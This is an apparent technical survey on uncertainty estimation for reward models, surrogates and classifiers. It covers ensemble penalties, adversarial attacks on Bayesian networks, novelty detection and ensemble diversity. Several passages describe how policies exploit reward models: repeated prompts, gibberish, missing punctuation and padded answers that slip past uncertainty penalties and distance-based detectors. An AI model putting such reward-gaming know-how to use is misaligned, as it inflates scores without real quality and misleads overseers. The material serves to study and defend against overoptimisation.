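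We can also work out how large $\beta$ must be. Under the light-tail assumption, the chance that an answer's error exceeds $t$ of its own standard deviations is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the chance that this happens to any of $n$ answers is at most $n e^{-t^2/2}$. Setting this bound to 5% gives $t = \sqrt{2\log(20n)}$, which is 3.4 for 16 answers and 4.5 for 1,024. With $\beta = t$, all the penalised scores are at or below the true quality at least 95% of the time, and $\beta$ must rise slowly as the search covers more answers. This works only if the ensemble's spread equals the true standard deviation of the error, and errors shared by the ensemble's members make the spread smaller than that.

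Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025) used simulated preferences to test whether disagreement between reward models tracks answer quality. They trained two reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds and measured quality with a larger gold model. On answers from the initial policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, close to the pure noise of the equal-variance case. On answers from a policy trained to make the two models disagree, it was −0.70. This stronger correlation is partly due to how they made the answers. The policy was trained to find answers that the first model scored high and the second scored low, so a large disagreement there means that the second model recognised a bad answer. They conclude that large disagreement is useful for finding bad answers, but that disagreement is a poor thing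 to penalise throughout training.

### An audit with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab checked their theory on public reward models. In one audit, two small language models each wrote up to 32 answers per prompt, and a reward model from another family stood in for true quality. A panel of four judges from three model families had an effective size of about 1.5. When the best of 32 answers was selected, the overstatement of its quality fell from 1.19 with one judge to 0.80 with four for one generator, and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality relative to the best available answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The single judge was always the same model, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the number of judges from the effect of which judges were used.

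Another audit avoided this problem by testing every subset of five judges on school mathematics questions, whose answers a program can check. On a scale where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, five judges overstated the selected answer by 0.107 less than a single judge did, averaged over all subsets of each size. The share of correct selections rose by only 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058).

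Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of combining the five scores. The plain mean selected a correct answer on 12 of 120 test questions. The uncertainty penalty, the minimum score and a covariance-based weighting each did so on 13, and the best single judge on 9. None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically reliable. The test was unlikely to detect a moderate difference, because the model that wrote the answers had only 360 million parameters and solved 3% of the questions. For most questions, none of its 32 attempts was correct. The result is consistent with a penalty adding little on ordinary answers, but Afrin and Shihab did not train a model against the judges, which is where a penalty would have the most to correct.

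They also derived a bound that assumes only that the scores have a limited range, not that their tails are light. When the variance was estimated from 80 pairs of answers, this bound was tighter than the range itself in none of 855 settings. They calculate that a useful estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Adversarial tests of Bayesian networks

Image classifiers are a harsher test. An adversarial attack alters an image slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier misclassifies it but a person still sees the same object. Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, much as training does with respect to the weights.

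Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that Bayesian averaging protects against such attacks. Natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and with unlimited data a large enough network fits every point on the surface. Attacks must then move away from the surface, where the data do not constrain the network. With an uninformative prior, for every posterior sample whose loss rises in some direction off the surface, there is an equally probable one whose loss falls in that direction. The average gradient is therefore zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. They also argued that bootstrapped ensembles should get no such protection, because resampling the data makes the networks differ along the surface but not away from it.

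The averaged prediction can have zero gradient on the surface and still be wrong at a distance from it. In the ReLU example from the section on exact averaging, the free weight averages to zero, so the averaged prediction at $(1, 0)$ has no slope in the direction of $x_2$. But at $(1, 30)$ the prediction was 13, when the right answer was 2.

Carbone and colleagues also reported experiments, including one in which a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97% accuracy on handwritten digits under a strong gradient-based attack. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found errors in the published code that made many of the gradients zero, so the attack had failed for numerical reasons. After they corrected the errors, accuracy fell to 2.2%. They dispute that the experiments support the theorem, but not the theorem itself.

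Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout and two kinds of variational inference. Under the stronger attack, accuracy on digits, clothing and small photographs fell below 7% for every method, about as low as for ordinary networks.

They also tested whether uncertainty could identify the altered images. Half the test images were altered, and the classifier refused the images it was least sure of, at refusal rates from 0 to 99%. Averaged over these rates, a perfect detector would reach an accuracy of 87.5% and random refusal 50%. On digits, attacks designed only to cause wrong predictions reduced accuracy to 25% for dropout and 35% for mean-field variational inference, so these methods tended to refuse the unaltered images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is close to exact averaging, scored 63%, and 60% when the attack also tried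 to lower its uncertainty. On clothing images it scored 48% and 41%. Its uncertainty was therefore still somewhat useful on digits, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing.

An attacker who knows the correct label has information that the model lacks, so even a correct posterior may fail against the attack. But the attack that also lowered uncertainty started from the network's own prediction instead of the true label, so a posterior with the right prior and likelihood would have stayed calibrated against it. Since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior closely, its poor results on clothing suggest that the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

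These attackers could see every weight and draw their own posterior samples, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning receives only scores. But the attacks had to stay close to a natural image, while a policy can produce any output.

### Designing molecules and materials

When chemists and engineers can't afford new measurements, they search for designs using a surrogate, a model trained only on past measurements. Researchers call this offline model-based optimisation.

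Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate on the search's own mistakes instead of estimating its uncertainty. During training, they start from designs in the dataset and change them over 50 steps in the direction that raises the prediction most. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the designs this produces, the surrogate $\hat f$ minimises

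$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)$$

The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers predictions on the designs that the search reached and raises them on the dataset, so that predictions do not become too low everywhere. The final search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions. The method needs only one network, so it does not rely on disagreement between ensemble members.

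The method gave the best results on four of seven tasks, which included protein sequences, superconducting materials and robot shapes. Its guarantee against overestimates covers only designs near the dataset and depends on several assumptions. If $\alpha$ is too large, the search can't move beyond the dataset, and there are no new measurements for tuning $\alpha$.

Newer theory gives reasons to doubt that accurate prediction is the right goal for a surrogate. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and the best designs as the main source of error, and derives stronger guarantees for surrogates trained to rank designs than for those trained to predict values. Ma and Zhao prove that the design a surrogate selects is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every pool if and only if the surrogate never ranks two designs in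 the wrong order when their true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. They also construct surrogates with nearly perfect $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, that select the worst possible design.

They therefore propose an audit that imitates the search. The auditor repeatedly draws a pool of candidates and measures only the one the surrogate scores highest. In the heavy-tailed example, where one prediction in 1,000 is 26 points too high, about two in three candidates selected from pools of 1,024 would be overrated, so ten measurements would almost certainly reveal the error. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can certify the selected designs with substantially fewer measurements.

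The audit was tested on 432 surrogate fits for problems where the true value of every candidate was known, mostly choosing settings and architectures for neural networks. With 120 rounds, its results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the search actually performed. For $R^2$, the correlation was as low as 0.33. These problems have fixed lists of candidates, and an audit no longer applies once the surrogate is retrained or the candidates change.

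Practical designs often combine safeguards. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses calibrated intervals and restricts the search to shapes close enough to their 20 nearest neighbours in the training data.

### Training on answers that fool a reward model

Bukharin and colleagues apply a similar idea to reward models, but use disagreement to decide which high-scoring answers should score lower. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model scores above its average for the initial policy's answers and another scores very low. They keep the answers on which the reward models disagree unusually strongly, pair each with an ordinary answer, and label the ordinary answer as better without asking a person. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and retrain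 the reward model from scratch.

The search worked on three leading public reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. When annotators compared 50 pairs per model, they agreed that the high-scoring answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The two lower percentages suggest that some of the automatic labels are wrong. The failures rarely carried over from one reward model to another, which is why disagreement could reveal them.

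After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the resulting reward model kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In the simulated setting, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the benefit was mainly protection against overoptimisation. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 83.99%, compared with 83.29% for the ordinary model. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers resemble one another. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

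Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses bad answers that all the reward models score highly. When the search stops succeeding, either no bad high-scoring answers remain or the two models share the remaining errors, and the search can't distinguish these cases. The conservative training of Trabucco and colleagues would also lower the scores of bad answers that both models overrate, but it would do the same to unusual answers that deserve high scores.

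## Why novelty detection misses familiar-looking errors

When all ensemble members make the same error, their disagreement does not reveal it, but the input that caused it may still look unlike the training data. A developer could therefore refuse unfamiliar inputs without estimating the size of the error, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. Most detectors reuse a classifier trained to distinguish the classes in the training data.

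### Two families of detector

Uncertainty-based detectors flag inputs for which the classifier's highest probability is low or the entropy of its prediction is high. Feature-based detectors use the features that enter the classifier's last layer, and flag inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If $z$ is the feature vector of the input, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features within classes, the squared distance is

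$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

so a deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training features vary little.

Researchers evaluate novelty detectors by the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither uncertainty-based nor feature-based detectors measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier can be unsure about a familiar image and confident about an unfamiliar one. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, explain this false confidence with a calculation. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 10% chance of showing one of the known classes, including a 9% chance of showing a truck. A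 classifier trained only on the known classes calculates probabilities as if the image must show one of them, so it gives "truck" a probability of 0.09/0.1, or 90%.

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three sets of unfamiliar images, using the highest class probability to judge whether an image was familiar. At the threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones also passed. This score barely distinguished photographs of striped textures from familiar images. Familiar photographs that showed several objects made the classifiers unsure, and the AUROC for separating them from images of new classes was only about 0.6. A language model classified 96% of familiar sentence pairs correctly, but at the threshold that passed 95% of those pairs, about 95% of the pairs from another dataset also passed, which is no better than chance.

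Feature distances also failed when unfamiliar images had features similar to those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. On larger networks, keeping only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset did worse on others, so choosing them required seeing the unfamiliar images first.

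### Ensembles, Bayesian methods and larger models

Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty instead, because it shrinks as training data accumulate even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to three classes of photographs, using a Laplace approximation. With more training data, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened, approaching the performance of the single MAP solution.

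The objection is right about such a last layer, whose parameters the data eventually determine, but it does not cover every Bayesian model. In the two-input model, exact inference stays uncertain at $(0, 3)$ for any number of training examples, whether or not the unseen input matters. Li and colleagues apply the same argument to deep ensembles, but did not test them separately on this point.

Larger models helped, though slowly. On images of new classes chosen to resemble the familiar ones, a detector using the highest class probability accepted 77% of unfamiliar images as familiar for a ResNet-50 and 56% for ViT-G/14, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image to see how well any feature-based detector could do. For ViT-G/14, its AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score. They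 call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one can't.

Training a network on examples of strange inputs helps if later strange inputs resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another method trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on a set of outliers. It improved the detection of most new classes but lowered the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10%.

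### Feature collapse

The network placed the dogs among the cats in feature space because nothing in the training task required it to tell them apart. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input to features that it learned from familiar ones.

Their toy example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional noise. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats $(1, 1000)$ exactly like $(1, 0)$. Whether that is a fault depends on what $x_2$ means, which can't be determined from the training data. A value of 1,000 should cause alarm if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on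 a distant planet.

Collapse doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary test data, so a developer can't detect it by checking accuracy. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows two networks with equal test accuracy, only one of which has collapsed.

### Networks that preserve distance

Several researchers have tried to prevent collapse by forcing networks to keep different inputs apart. The method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUQ, gives each class a centre $e_c$ in feature space and measures how close the input's features $f(x)$ come to it:

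$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x)-e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of the centre vector and $\sigma$ is a chosen length-scale. The network is uncertain when no $K_c$ is close to 1. A penalty during training keeps the length of the gradient of $\sum_c K_c$ with respect to the input near 1, so that the output is neither too sensitive nor too insensitive to changes in the input.

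The penalty can't guarantee this. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and the gradient is only one direction in that space. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect on directions at right angles to the gradient. In their experiments, it still raised the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927, close to the 0.933 of an ensemble of five, though it lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. For telling clothing from handwritten digits, DUQ scored 0.955 and the ensemble 0.861, but DUQ scored 0.948 even without the penalty.

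Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from the worst case. If the labels outside the training region could be anything, the safest prediction there is equal probability for every class. This requires the network to know how far an input is from the training data, so they ask that the features $h(x)$ satisfy

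$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

for any two inputs, with $0 < L_1 < 1 < L_2$. The left side rules out collapse. Their method, SNGP, limits how far each layer can stretch its input, and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process whose variance grows with distance from the training features.

The limit works because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer stretches differences between inputs by at most a factor $c < 1$, the sum scales them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. But these bounds multiply from layer to layer. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, they allow the network to shrink one difference a thousandfold and stretch another 58-fold.

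Liu and colleagues report that SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and detection on images and on requests to a chatbot. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such two-sided bounds reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, while training the network to reconstruct its input does not. It also found that a network forced to encode colour did worse on coloured digits after training on ordinary ones, because colour had no bearing on the digit.

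The bounds also depend on the choice of distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that limiting how much each layer can stretch distances amounts to choosing Euclidean distance, and that a good measure is hard to choose for complex data. Under Euclidean distance, shifting a photograph by a few pixels can be a bigger change than replacing a small object in it.

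A newer benchmark gives these networks some support. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generated artificial outcomes for the inputs of 13 real datasets, so that they knew the true posterior. For numerical outputs, they define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the true posterior plus the squared gap between its mean and the model's prediction. Of 17 methods, SNGP and another based on Gaussian processes came closest to this quantity. Most of the others tracked the variance but missed the gap, which is the model's own bias. The datasets were tables of numbers, where the distance between two rows is easier to interpret than the distance between two texts.

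### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Detecting novelty is different from detecting errors, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about one that looks ordinary. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, show how much this matters by separating two kinds of change in a text. A semantic shift introduces new classes, while a background shift changes the subject or style but leaves the labels meaningful. They compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity as ways to detect these shifts. Perplexity is higher when a language model trained on the familiar data assigns a text lower probability. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

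| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in five categories | News in 36 other categories | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs built to mislead by word overlap | 0.550 | 0.983 |
| Sentence pairs | The same kind of pair with "and true is true" added five times | 0.516 | 0.196 |

Perplexity picked out nearly all the business reviews, but the film-review classifier labeled 94.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.8% of film reviews. Rejecting the business reviews would have discarded mostly correct predictions. Confidence barely distinguished the two sets, which was appropriate because the classifier was about equally accurate on both.

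The pairs with word overlap show the opposite problem. In the training data, sentences that shared many words usually agreed in meaning, and the classifier relied on this pattern where it no longer held. The overlap gave no sign that its predictions were unreliable. In the last row, the repeated phrase gave the text lower perplexity under the language model than ordinary text, so a detector based on perplexity would have accepted the altered pairs first.

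The size of the shift also affects detection. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that there is no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar images. They sorted images into an 8 × 8 grid by how far their content and style lay from the closest familiar image, and ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50. Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40 points out of 100 from the smallest content shift to the largest, whereas the size of the style shift made little difference. On generated images with drastic styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors reacted to the style. An optimiser usually moves a policy away from the training answers gradually, so the policy first passes through the small shifts that these detectors handle worst.

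Novelty detection fails completely under concept shift. Suppose a company's raters have preferred long answers for months, and the company then tells them to prefer short ones. The prompts and answers stay the same, so a detector that uses only them has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however well its network preserves distance.

### A familiar answer with a wrong score

Reward models can have a similar problem even when what people want stays the same. Suppose raters compared answers of 100 to 300 words, and an extra 100 words made an answer win 62% of the time because longer answers usually contained more information. A reward model that learns only from length would add 0.5 points per 100 words.

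The policy now restates a 100-word answer until it reaches 300 words. This raises the score by 1 point, which implies that people would prefer the padded version 73% of the time. But they would prefer it at most half the time, because it tells them nothing new. The padded answer resembles the reward model's training data, since many training answers had 300 words and its words and sentences are ordinary. Three reward models with learned slopes of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 per 100 words would raise the score by 0.96, 1.00 and 1.04, so an uncertainty penalty with $\beta = 1$ would remove only 0.04 of the 1-point error. Measurements on reward ensembles show that policies do learn to pad in practice.

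This is covariate shift with respect to the full text, because people judge a padded answer as they always would have, but it is concept shift with respect to length, the only feature the model kept. Answers of 300 words used to be 1 point better than answers of 100 words, and now they are not. Because of feature collapse, a detector that uses the model's features can't detect a change that is in principle detectable from the full text.

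A reward model that also encoded repetition might flag the padded answer, but nothing in its training would have led it to encode repetition. Even then, moderate padding would look normal if many training answers had ended with a short summary. Perplexity would not help either, judging by the sentence pairs in which repetition made the text more familiar.

### What a limit on distance can do

A detector that misses some errors can still limit how far optimisation moves from the training data. In the example, a policy with no limit could write 3,000 words and score 14.5 points above the 100-word answer. If the detector refuses anything over 300 words, the overstatement can't exceed 1 point.

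The general argument is simple. Suppose that over a unit of distance the score changes by at most $L_r$ and the true quality by at most $L_q$. If the reward model's error on some training answer is at most $\varepsilon$, then its error on an answer at distance $\delta$ from it is at most

$$\varepsilon + (L_r + L_q)\,\delta$$

The bound requires a distance under which nearby answers have similar quality. In a feature space that records only length, the padded answer and an informative 300-word answer are at distance zero but differ by 1 point in quality. No value of $L_q$ allows a difference in quality at distance zero, so the bound doesn't apply.

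Even with a good distance measure, the detector's limit must be wide enough to accept ordinary answers, and in many dimensions such a limit can also admit answers with large errors. Suppose a reward model uses 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training answers. None of them affects quality, but the model has wrongly given each a slope of 0.1. For ordinary answers the errors mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 1. The optimiser can instead set every feature to 1, so the errors all have the same sign and add up to 10 points. Each feature is then only one standard deviation from its mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 100, exactly the average for training answers, so the detector accepts the answer.

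To keep the overstatement down to 1 point, the distance limit would have to be 1, and almost every ordinary answer is farther away than that. A check on the score itself would work better, since 10 points is far above anything in the training data, but it would also reject an answer that really was 10 points better.

Limits on the whole policy have a similar weakness, since the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments acted only like early stopping. A developer can use such a penalty to avoid the worst overoptimisation, but she needs fresh human labels to know where to stop.

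## Training ensemble members to disagree away from the data

The three reward models that learned to score length agree about padded answers because nothing in their training pushed them to differ. Several training methods are meant to make ensemble members disagree. The mildest vary only the data or the starting weights, and the most direct add a loss term that favors different outputs across members.

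### Different data and more members

Bootstrapping adds little uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs, as the two-input model showed. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a case in which it adds none. If an agent has received a reward of zero in every situation so far, every resample contains only zero rewards, and all ensemble members may learn to predict zero even in situations the agent has never met.

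Adding members to an ensemble doesn't prevent overconfidence away from the training data. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, trained small networks on a curve with data in only two regions. Ensembles of 4 and 120 networks both gave confident predictions in a region without data. Pretraining each member separately makes the members differ more, but it takes a lot of compute for large models.

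### Spread drawn from a prior

Randomised prior functions give each member a permanent source of difference. Member $k$ predicts

$$f_k(x) + \beta\,p_k(x)$$

where $p_k$ is a random network that training never changes and $\beta$ sets its scale. Training adjusts only $f_k$, so that the sum fits the data. The members therefore agree on the training inputs, where $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, but elsewhere the random part can show through.

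For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this gives exact samples from the posterior. Each member draws its own weights $\tilde w$ from the prior, adds fresh noise to the labels to get $\tilde y_n$, and minimises

$$\sum_n (\tilde y_n - w^\top x_n)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,\|w - \tilde w\|^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the prior. In the two-input model, the data do not constrain $w_2$, so each member keeps the value it drew. With $\tau = 1$ the ensemble predicts 0 ± 3 at $(0, 3)$, like the exact posterior, and weight decay on $f_k$ no longer removes the spread. Without the noise in the labels, the spread of $w_1$ would be 0.01 instead of the correct 0.10.

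The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, where pulling the weights towards a random draw and adding a random function are no longer equivalent. Osband and colleagues compared the two on a task in which an agent must move right $N$ times in a row, with a small penalty per step, before it receives any reward. Random exploration needs about $2^N$ episodes to learn this. With ensembles of 20, only the version with added functions learned long chains, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Pulling the weights towards their starting values gave little or no benefit. Osband and colleagues suggest that a constraint on a huge number of weights controls the output poorly. The experiment shows that the added functions preserve useful disagreement about unseen situations, but it doesn't measure calibration, because an agent can explore well with a spread that is several times too large.

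*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) instead uses anchored ensembles, in which a penalty pulls each member's weights towards their own draw from the prior, and each member starts training from a separate random point. *Which Model to Trust* (2021), a comparison of models for reinforcement learning, explains that this method provably samples from the posterior under two conditions that neural networks only partly meet.

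*RewardUQ* uses the starting weights themselves as anchors. Leaving out the term that centres the scores, it trains $K$ reward heads by minimising

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathcal L(\theta_k) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\big\|\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{init}}\big\|^2\Big)$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the usual loss on human comparisons and $d$ is the number of parameters in a head. Since *RewardUQ* sets weight decay to zero, weights that the data leave free would keep their starting values anyway, so the anchor can matter only for weights that the data constrain weakly. *RewardUQ* chose $\lambda$ by performance on comparisons like those in training, and for two of its ten base models the best value was zero. It does not report what the anchor contributes by itself.

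In all these methods, whoever chooses the prior determines the scale of the disagreement. Osband and colleagues note that it is an open question which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning.

### Repulsion between members

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, let the members interact during training. In an ordinary ensemble with weight decay, each member climbs towards a peak of the posterior, and several may reach the same one. Their method adds a force that pushes members apart:

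$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right)$$

The kernel $k(w_i,w_j) = \exp(-\|w_i-w_j\|^2/h)$ is near 1 for members that are close together and near 0 for distant ones. The fraction estimates how steeply the density of members rises at $w_i$, so subtracting it moves the member towards emptier regions. The two forces balance when the members are distributed like the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin prove convergence to the posterior as the number of members grows without limit, which gives little assurance about five or ten members in a space of millions of weights.

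Ensemble members can also have different weights but make the same predictions, for example when one is a copy of another with two hidden units swapped. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore propose a second version, in which the kernel compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists features and input gradients as other quantities researchers have used to make members repel one another.

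Repulsion between outputs on training inputs can't move weights that have no effect on those outputs. In the two-input model, $x_2$ is always zero in training, so the repulsion never moves $w_2$. In a deep network, pushing predictions apart on the training data also changes them elsewhere, because the weights are shared, but the method doesn't control by how much. Output repulsion worked well on a one-dimensional curve, where it closely reproduced the uncertainty that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo finds between two clusters of data, while repulsion between weights missed that uncertainty.

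The results on images were mixed. The table compares an ordinary ensemble with the simplest version of each kind of repulsion. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits for the networks trained on clothing, and house numbers for the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Ordinary ensemble | 91.1% | 0.012 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
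| Clothing | Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.014 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Clothing | Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 0.015 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ensemble | 85.6% | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.053 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between outputs | 84.9% | 0.044 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

On CIFAR-10, repulsion between outputs made disagreement better at detecting unfamiliar images, but the ordinary ensemble's entropy detected them better still. Repulsion also lowered accuracy, contradicting D'Angelo and Fortuin's remark that all their methods are more accurate than standard ensembles. The calibration errors are for ordinary test images, so they don't measure calibration under shift.

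### Rewarding disagreement on extra inputs

Jain and colleagues reward disagreement directly, on inputs that need no labels. Their method, Maximizing Overall Diversity (MOD), minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal L(\theta_m) \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu_1(x),\dots,\mu_M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\mu_m(x)$ is member $m$'s prediction and $Q$ is the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. They prove that, if the future distribution of inputs could be anything, the uniform distribution has the smallest worst-case KL divergence from it. They advise using the largest $\gamma$ that does not worsen predictions on held-out familiar data.

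The main test of MOD used 38 datasets, each measuring how strongly one protein binds to every DNA sequence of eight bases. Ensembles of four networks trained on 300 sequences, none from the 10% with the strongest binding, and then predicted the binding of that 10%. These resemble the sequences an optimiser would look for. MOD's log loss on them averaged 0.715, compared with 0.749 for an ordinary ensemble, and MOD did better on 26 of the 38 proteins. The ordinary ensemble's log loss on familiar sequences was −0.427 (it can be negative for numerical outputs), so MOD removed only about 3% of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar sequences. In a harder test, networks trained on photographs of men estimated the ages of the oldest 10% of people, and MOD lowered the log loss from 1.31 to 1.13.

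MOD also helped in a search for sequences that bind strongly. In each of 30 rounds, Jain and colleagues measured the sequences with the highest predicted binding plus uncertainty, then retrained the ensemble on the results. For 26 proteins, the best sequence found with MOD was closer to the true best than the one found with an ordinary ensemble. The search added uncertainty to the score because measuring a sequence would correct any mistake in its prediction, whereas a reward model's uncertainty penalty subtracts it, usually with no measurement afterward.

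Nothing in this loss makes the disagreement the right size. In the two-input model, suppose weight decay adds $c\,w_2^2$ to each member's loss, and the average of $x_2^2$ over the extra inputs is $q$. If the members' values of $w_2$ have mean zero and variance $V$, the terms that depend on $w_2$ add up to

$$(c - \gamma q)\,V$$

When $\gamma q$ is less than $c$, training shrinks $V$ to zero. When it is greater, $V$ grows until something else, such as a bound on the output, stops it. Deep networks behave less extremely because their weights also have to fit the data, but the amount of disagreement still depends on $\gamma$ and not on how wrong the prediction might plausibly be. Testing on data similar to the training set can show that $\gamma$ is large enough to hurt accuracy, but it can't show that the spread elsewhere is right.

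### Finding rival explanations

Members can disagree without representing different ideas about the task. If one classifier labels every unfamiliar image "cow" or "camel" by its background, a second that always gives the opposite label disagrees completely, but it relies on the background too. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, aim for rules that use different features. Their method, DivDis, trains several output heads on a shared network. All of them must fit the labelled data, and each pair must make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. For heads $i$ and $j$, the added loss is the mutual information

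$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

which is high both when two heads always agree and when they always contradict each other. An optional term stops a head from giving every unlabelled input the same class. People then label the few inputs on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets most of them right.

The clearest test used labelled photographs in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two and 36.0% for the better member of that ensemble, chosen with the same labelling procedure. On a large set of tumour images from several hospitals, DivDis correctly classified 90.4% of images from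 an unseen hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method that used unlabelled images.

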